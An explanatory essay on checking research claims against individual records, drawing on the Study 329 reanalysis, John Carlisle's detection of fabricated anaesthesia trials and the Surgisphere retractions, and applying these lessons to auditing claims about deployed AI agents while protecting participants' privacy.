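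Researchers who want data on individual patients usually apply to a controlled platform. Vivli, a non-profit organisation, handles trials from many companies and universities. The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project deals mainly with trials by Johnson & Johnson, and Yale's researchers, not the company, decide who gets access. Applicants explain their planned study and promise not to identify anyone. They then typically work on the platform's own servers and take away only their results. Some risk remains even with these restrictions, for example for patients with rare diseases, who are easier to identify because there are so few of them. PHUSE, an industry group, has published a white paper on rare diseases.

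### The forms behind Study 329

A reanalysis of an antidepressant trial called Study 329 showed how much can depend on individual records. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, gave 275 depressed adolescents either its drug paroxetine (Paxil), an older antidepressant or a placebo. In 2001 a psychiatric journal published a paper describing Paxil as safe and effective for adolescents. The New York attorney general sued GSK in 2004 over suppressed and misreported trial data. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle US charges, some of which concerned its promotion of Paxil for adolescents.

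For *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) went back to GSK's records. The company let them see about 77,000 pages of patients' forms with the names removed, but only through a remote connection that prevented printing or downloading. One researcher had to read the pages on a screen and take notes by hand.

The team thought this was a bad way to work, and Jureidini and Nardo complained about it in The BMJ while the project was under way, in *Inadequacy of remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis of data* (2014). GSK's chief medical officer replied in *GlaxoSmithKline on its remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis* (Shannon, 2014) that he was sorry they had had difficulty and that the company had built the system to help researchers. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, the reanalysis eventually drew on the forms of 34% of the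 participants.

That was enough for Le Noury and colleagues to conclude instead that paroxetine was neither effective nor safe for this age group. The BMJ reports that the 2001 paper counted 265 adverse events among patients on the drug, while the reanalysis counted 481. The number of recorded suicidal or self-injurious events among the 93 patients on paroxetine rose from 5 to 11. The original researchers had classified some events under milder headings, such as "mood lability" for what the new team considered suicidality.

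They reached this conclusion without contacting any patients, because the dispute was over what to call the events on the forms, not whether the patients existed. An outsider could count DateBench's 510 agreements to meet again in the same way, using coded conversations. Preferably, they would have better tools than GSK provided, such as a way to search the text and save notes inside the secure system.

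Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that the journal attached a warning to the original paper only in September 2025, ten years after the reanalysis and three weeks after a lawyer sued to have the paper retracted. The warning did not specify the concerns. A judge has since dismissed the lawsuit, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*.

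### Invented patients

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, could not assume that the patients in submitted trials were real. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) describes how he examined 526 trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, he obtained a spreadsheet with a row for each patient. He coloured the cells by value, sorted the columns and looked for repeated sequences.

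Carlisle had to sort one spreadsheet's 536 rows by the patients' age, height and weight before he noticed that the researchers had copied blocks of data. Three trials from one group had some patients in common, but with different ages, heights or weights. The researchers who ran another trial explained that a medical student had made up the data for them. Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its false data made it worthless.

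| Trials | Number | With false data | "Zombies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without patient records | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| With patient records | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Records requested before March 2019, mostly on suspicion | 16 | 8 (50%) | 5 (31%) |
| Records requested later, mostly as routine | 137 | 59 (43%) | 35 (26%) |

At first, Carlisle requested records for trials he already suspected, so he was bound to find more fraud among them. But in early 2019 the journal began routinely requesting records from the countries that submitted the most trials, and the rate of fraud among trials with records hardly fell. Those countries were not a random selection, so a comparison within one country is more informative. Carlisle found false data in 4 of 47 trials from mainland China before the change, when he had records for only eight, and in 23 of 49 afterwards, when he had records for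 all but one. It is very unlikely that Chinese trials suddenly became five times worse, so most of the increase probably came from being able to see the records.

However, the 44% is not a rate of fraud, because Carlisle's definition of false data included wrong calculations and other mistakes that could be honest. In the later period, he also had records for 29 trials from outside the seven countries covered by the routine requests, probably in most cases because the journal had provisionally accepted them. By the counts in his paper, 12 of these trials contained false data, but he considered only one a zombie. He knew where each trial came from when he judged it, and he acknowledges that this may have biased him.

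Summary figures would have revealed much less. Carlisle also tested whether the average ages, weights and similar figures for each group of patients were consistent with random assignment. In 61 of the 73 trials with false data, this test did not flag a problem at his usual threshold. Someone who checked only the published averages would have accepted most of these trials, just as someone who only adds up the figures in DateBench's table would accept a forged one.

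Registration did not identify the bad trials either. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) re-examined 209 of the submissions. Researchers had registered 33 of the 35 worst trials in advance (94%), almost the same share as for the rest (93%). Patient records were available for all 35, and the journal usually needed them to detect the problem. Registration is meant to stop researchers from hiding trials or changing their goals, but someone who invents patients can still register the trial.

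Requesting the records can also improve honest work. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2025) describes the journal's requests for anonymised records from 68 submitted trials. Researchers sent the records for 59 trials (87%), although most had not mentioned in their papers that the data were available. Six groups found errors in their own papers after the request. One group withdrew its paper without sending anything. Bramley suggests that researchers cooperated because they wanted the journal to accept their work, an incentive that disappears once a paper is published.

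### Surgisphere

In 2020 two leading medical journals, The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine, published studies without seeing the records behind them. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company. The Lancet study, published on 22 May, linked the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to more deaths and dangerous heart rhythms, and the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of a large trial. According to The Scientist's *Disputed Hydroxychloroquine Study Brings Scrutiny to Surgisphere*, the study's claimed database covered 96,032 covid-19 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents, and only Surgisphere could access it. Three weeks before the Lancet study, the New England Journal of Medicine had published a study of heart drugs that used Surgisphere data on 8,910 patients at 169 hospitals, according to TCTMD's *COVID-19 Upset*.

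Critics of the Lancet study started with its totals. Mahase's *Covid-19* reports on an open letter from 146 researchers, who noticed that the study included more hospital deaths in Australia than the whole country had recorded. The study also implied that Surgisphere-linked hospitals with sophisticated electronic records had handled nearly a quarter of Africa's cases. The researchers had asked which hospitals took part, but the study's authors had refused to say.

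Surgisphere replied that one Asian hospital had been listed under Australia by mistake. The Lancet's correction moved 546 patients from Australia to Asia, so the revised figures still added up. This might have satisfied the critics if they had only been able to check the arithmetic.

Critics could also ask the hospitals. In an interview in Menzies School of Health Research's *Major research papers retracted over data controversy*, one critic recalls that Joshua Davis, head of the Australasian Society for Infectious Diseases, contacted the big Australian hospitals, and that none had heard of Surgisphere or given it any data. Their answers were much better evidence than the odd totals, and the hospitals could provide them without looking up any patients.

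Three of the Lancet paper's four authors then commissioned an independent audit, with the consent of the fourth, Sapan Desai, who founded Surgisphere. The auditors were to find out where the records came from, confirm that the database was complete and repeat the analysis. *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020) reports that the auditors withdrew because Surgisphere would not send them the full dataset, its client contracts or the full report of an earlier audit. Surgisphere said that doing so would violate client agreements and confidentiality requirements.

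Christian Funck-Brentano, who had co-written a commentary on the study, urged Desai to accept an audit because auditors can keep what they see confidential. He told Retraction Watch that he never got a reply (*A month after Surgisphere paper retraction, Lancet retracts, replaces hydroxychloroquine editorial*, 2020).

Patient confidentiality was a poor reason to withhold the contracts, though it might have justified removing names from the dataset. The contracts need not have mentioned any patients, and they could have shown that the hospitals had agreed to take part. If the contracts really prohibited sending data elsewhere, Surgisphere could have let the auditors examine it on the company's own computers, or given them the names of five hospitals to phone in confidence.

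Both journals retracted the studies on 4 June, 13 days after the Lancet paper came out. Mehra, Desai and colleagues (2020) admitted in *Retraction*, the notice for the heart-drug study, that not all of them had had access to the raw data. The World Health Organization had resumed its trial on 3 June, according to CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study*. The Lancet's editor later called the paper a fabrication, and a Surgisphere employee told The New York Times that she knew of only one hospital that had signed a contract with the company.

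Elizabeth Loder, head of research at The BMJ, says in Wise, *Data transparency*, that the fraud came out quickly because the topic was so prominent, and that editors and reviewers have trouble detecting carefully made-up data. A study of a less controversial drug might have stood for years. Tracey Brown of the charity Sense about Science told Wise that people who put their names to an analysis without having seen the data are committing research fraud. A university that puts its name to a lab's deployment claim should therefore insist that at least one of its own researchers can open the records.

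### Without consent, hospitals or inspectors

Surgisphere's study claimed to use records of patients whom doctors had already treated. Only Surgisphere, which wanted readers to believe the result, could see those records. The study was not a drug trial, and few of the usual checks applied to it. Most claims about deployed AI agents are more like this study than like a drug trial.

The largest difference from a drug trial is consent. A monitor can open a patient's file because the patient signed a form allowing it. An ethics board may sometimes let researchers work without consent, but DateBench's matches would still not expect a stranger to compare their messages with a spreadsheet. A lab that recruits volunteers can copy the trial system almost exactly by including the monitor's visit in the consent form. A lab that approaches strangers can't do this, so it should rely first on checks that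 don't require anyone to read about those strangers.

Naming the organisations involved is one such check. DateBench does not name the dating app, just as Surgisphere did not name its hospitals. Naming an app with millions of members would not reveal who the 1,277 matches were, and the app's staff could confirm whether the 15 profiles had existed without reading any messages. A lab that claims its agent negotiated with 200 piano tuners could name the trade association whose members it wrote to. Naming an organisation would be less safe if it were small or its purpose were sensitive, such as an addiction clinic with 30 patients.

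Hospitals keep medical files to treat people, so most of a patient's file would exist without the trial. The dating app's records are independent in the same way, and arguably more so, since DateBench doesn't pay the app, whereas drug companies usually pay doctors for each patient they enrol. But hospitals sign a contract to let monitors in, and the app has no such obligation.

A lab could also publish or hand over a table of numbers for analysts like Carlisle to examine. DateBench's table could have a row for each conversation, with the model, the outcome, the length of each message and the delay before each reply, but no text or clock times. If the average conversation had 20 messages, the table would contain about 25,000 delays, whereas the typical spreadsheet Carlisle received had about 4,600 cells in total. Somebody who had copied and pasted conversations to reach 1,277 conversations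 would probably leave repeated sequences.

This would catch lazy forgers better than skilled ones. In 2023, eye surgeons had GPT-4 invent a dataset for a trial of two operations. Specialists noticed, among other things, that too many of the patients' ages ended in 7 or 8. Current models could probably avoid such an obvious pattern, and two of them exchanging messages would produce natural delays.

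The EMA's group-size rule could help make the table safe. Suppose the team wants to include each match's sex, one of six age bands and which of the 15 profiles they talked to. That gives 180 groups with an average of only seven people, so many would be too small. If the team listed the model instead of the profile, there would be 60 groups with an average of 21 people, and it could then merge any that still had fewer than 12.

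A woman who knew her husband's age and had guessed that he was on the app would find at least 12 matching rows. But if all of them recorded a phone number, she would learn that he had given his, even without knowing which row was his. The team should look for groups like this before releasing the table. The rule also works only for details that fit in columns, not for the conversations themselves.

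Running a trial in several places is another useful habit from medicine. None of the 35 worst trials that Bramley and colleagues examined took place at more than one hospital. The sample is too small to rule out chance, but the pattern makes sense, because a forger at one hospital can't easily control the data from the others. Three universities could each run the same agent on their own volunteers, keep separate records and publish separate totals. An outsider could then question three research teams, none of which would need access to the others' participants.

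Drug regulators have much more power than anyone who checks a deployment claim today. A drug company lets inspectors in because it can't sell the drug without approval, but an AI lab can announce that its agent collected 355 phone numbers without anyone's approval. Data-protection authorities in the EU can enter a company's premises and demand personal data, but they do this to check whether the company handled the data lawfully, not whether its reported success rate is correct.

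Consumer regulators come closer, at least when a lab uses a claim to sell something. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. The commission probably couldn't act against a research group that publishes a result but sells nothing.

*Anaesthesia* had no power to inspect anyone, but it got records for 87% of the trials it asked about because researchers wanted to publish in it. Journals and conferences could ask for a coded table before accepting a paper on agents, and large customers could ask for one before signing a contract based on a lab's success rate. They should ask early, because a lab has much less reason to cooperate once it has the publication or the sale.
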